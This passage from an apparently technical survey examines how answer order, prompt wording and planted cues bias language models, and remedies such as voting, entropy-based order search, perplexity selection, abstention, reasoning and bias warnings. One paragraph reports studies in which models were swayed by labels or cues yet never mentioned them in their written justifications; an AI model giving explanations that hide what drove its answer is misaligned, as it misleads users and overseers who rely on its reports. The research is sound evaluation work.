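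where $|Q|$ and $|O|$ are the lengths of the question, with any passage, and of the options. The table applies this to a question of 100 tokens and to one with a passage, 2,000 tokens in all. The options take 60 tokens in both cases.

| Orders | Short question | Short, with reuse | Long question | Long, with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 2,060 | 2,060 |
| 4 | 640 | 340 | 8,240 | 2,240 |
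| 24 | 3,840 | 1,540 | 49,440 | 3,440 |

Guda and colleagues report savings of up to 54.4% on real benchmarks. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters. Voting raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on ARC's science questions from 80.4% to 83.9%, and on a set with eight options per question from 73.7% to 94.7%. But it lowered Phi-2's accuracy on ARC from 55.2% to 45.5%. They report no result for four rotations, which improved average accuracy on ARC in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

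Fine-tuning can replace the repeated runs, so that the model needs only one run per question. Guda and colleagues train a very small set of added weights to reduce how much each option's probability varies across orders. This training requires no answer key. A model could meet that goal by giving every option the same probability, so they also penalize probabilities that are too even. On average, the method cut the variance by 58%, but for Phi-2 the reduction was only 16% to 20% on three of the datasets. The training also rewards consistency whether or not the answer is right. When they trained Llama 3.2-3B on one dataset and tested it on the others, its variance fell by 86%, but its accuracy fell by 8.5% relative to its original value.

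Voting averages out the model's preference for A but doesn't remove it. This hardly matters to someone who needs an answer to a particular question, because the answer no longer depends on an arbitrary order. It matters more to someone evaluating the model, because a good score after voting is weak evidence of how the model will behave when others ask it only once. An answer that stays the same across orders can also be wrong. If one option carries a misleading cue, such as a false claim that an expert endorsed it, the cue moves with the option and influences every vote.

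### Searching for a better prompt

Instead of combining several prompts, a user can try to pick a good one. Labelled examples would make this easy, but people who rely on a few demonstrations usually have none to spare. Lu and colleagues use the model's own output instead. For each of the 24 orders of four demonstrations, they let the model continue the prompt and write new examples. They pool these, discard the labels the model gave them, and have the model label the whole pool once with each order. They then calculate the entropy of the predicted labels,

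$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the pool that received label $v$. An order that makes the model answer "positive" 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.20, and one that gives an even split has 0.69. They keep the four orders with the highest entropy.

This works because most bad orders make the model repeat one label. The average improvement was 13% of the original score, but most of it came from small models. Across 11 tasks, the average score of GPT-2 with 0.8 billion parameters rose from 57.5 to 67.0, while the best four orders would have given 72.2. The largest GPT-3 model gained only about one point, from 80.6 to 81.7. The method also assumes that the true labels are fairly balanced, and it would rate an order highly if it made the model guess at random. *Order Matters*, by Li and colleagues, covers newer models and concludes that orders that work well everywhere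 are hard to find, so a user would have to repeat the search for each task and model.

The wording of an instruction can matter as much as the order of examples. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, asked the 175-billion-parameter OPT model to sort news articles by topic. It was right 40.9% of the time when the prompt asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when it asked for "the most accurate label for this news article". They suspected that models do better with wording that resembles their training data, and measured this by perplexity,

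$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the prompt's tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10, and more predictable text scores lower.

One prompt selection method starts from a few handwritten prompts. GPT-3 paraphrases them, another model translates them into other languages and back, and the user keeps the versions with the lowest average perplexity. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with BLOOM. Perplexity and accuracy had a strong negative correlation on the news task (−0.77 for the largest OPT model), but a weak positive one on film reviews and offensive tweets. Choosing familiar, low-perplexity wording also offers no particular protection against shortcuts, because the model learned its associations from familiar text.

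### Declining to answer

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, treat unstable answers as a sign that the model may be wrong. They reword the instruction or reorder the demonstrations and measure sensitivity, the share of these variations that change the model's prediction. Their method, SenSel, withholds the model's answer when sensitivity exceeds a threshold.

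Sensitive predictions were more often wrong. Varying human-written instructions gave an average correlation of about −0.4 between sensitivity and accuracy. SenSel also had a higher F1 score, averaged over different shares of questions answered, than a rule that declines to answer when the model's highest probability is low. The gain was 4.1 points on GPT-J and 5.0 on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with varied instructions, and 3.0 and 1.4 points with reordered demonstrations.

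A model with a strong label bias can look reliable under this test because it gives the same answer whatever the prompt. When Chen and colleagues corrected the label bias first, the measured sensitivity roughly doubled. Any other shortcut that the prompt variations don't affect causes the same problem. A model that always answers "contradiction" when the input contains "not" will do so under every rewording of the instruction, and SenSel will accept the answer.

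### Reasoning as a remedy

The most common change of format today is to have the model reason before answering, either by asking for a chain of thought or by using a model trained to produce one. The user doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, and reasoning usually improves accuracy too. The best evidence that reasoning also reduces shortcuts is for answer position. In recent models, it more than halved the average position gap on English multiple-choice questions.

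The results for misleading cues are less encouraging. In Shortcut Suite, reasoning hardly narrowed the gap between the negation questions and unaltered ones. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) tested phrases that suggest careful thought without adding any, such as "wait" in a wrong option. Ordinary models resisted these cues about 10% better than reasoning models, and both were more vulnerable on questions of preference than on questions of fact. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured six biases from human psychology and found that the reasoning version of a model family was never less biased than the non-reasoning version.

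These findings are compatible with the gains on position bias. An option's place in a list gives no reason to choose it, but a thoughtful-sounding phrase can become part of the model's reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help most when the cue has no apparent meaning.

A user also cannot rely on a model's written explanation to reveal what influenced its answer, as the planted-cue experiments showed. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same in models that compare two responses. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured responses labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and responses labelled as having a human author over those with an unknown one, but never mentioned these labels in their justifications.

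Combining reasoning with voting also uses many tokens. If a model writes 2,000 tokens before each answer, asking the short question in all 24 orders takes about 52,000 tokens, and reusing the question saves only 2,300 of them.

### Warning the model about a bias

A warning against bias adds only a sentence to the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested several light remedies, including such a warning, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. The experimenters put a cue that appealed to authority in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They counted harmful flips, where the cue turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and helpful flips, where it did the reverse. The remedies reduced the harmful flips but never eliminated them, and often reduced the helpful ones by more. A judge that discounts authority also loses the information that an authority sometimes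 provides. The experimenters knew which cue to expect when they wrote the warning, so a more general one would probably do worse.

Directing a model's attention to the cue may work better than a general warning to be careful. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, models asked to restate a number they had seen earlier were less likely to be drawn towards it in their estimates. The average effect appeared on all five test items, but it was not statistically significant, and DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite effect. When training has taught the shortcut, as in Wichers and colleagues' restaurant-review experiment, a corrective instruction at test time works much less well than inoculation.

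Warnings, masking and placeholders all require someone to identify the cue first. The warnings in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, name the bias under test, such as professional formatting or a made-up citation. Song and colleagues point out that most remedies for prompted models assume the shortcut is known. To use reordering, a user only has to suspect that order matters and doesn't need to know which position the model prefers. Because weakening one shortcut can strengthen others, a user who has fixed one cue should retest the new prompt on other cues.
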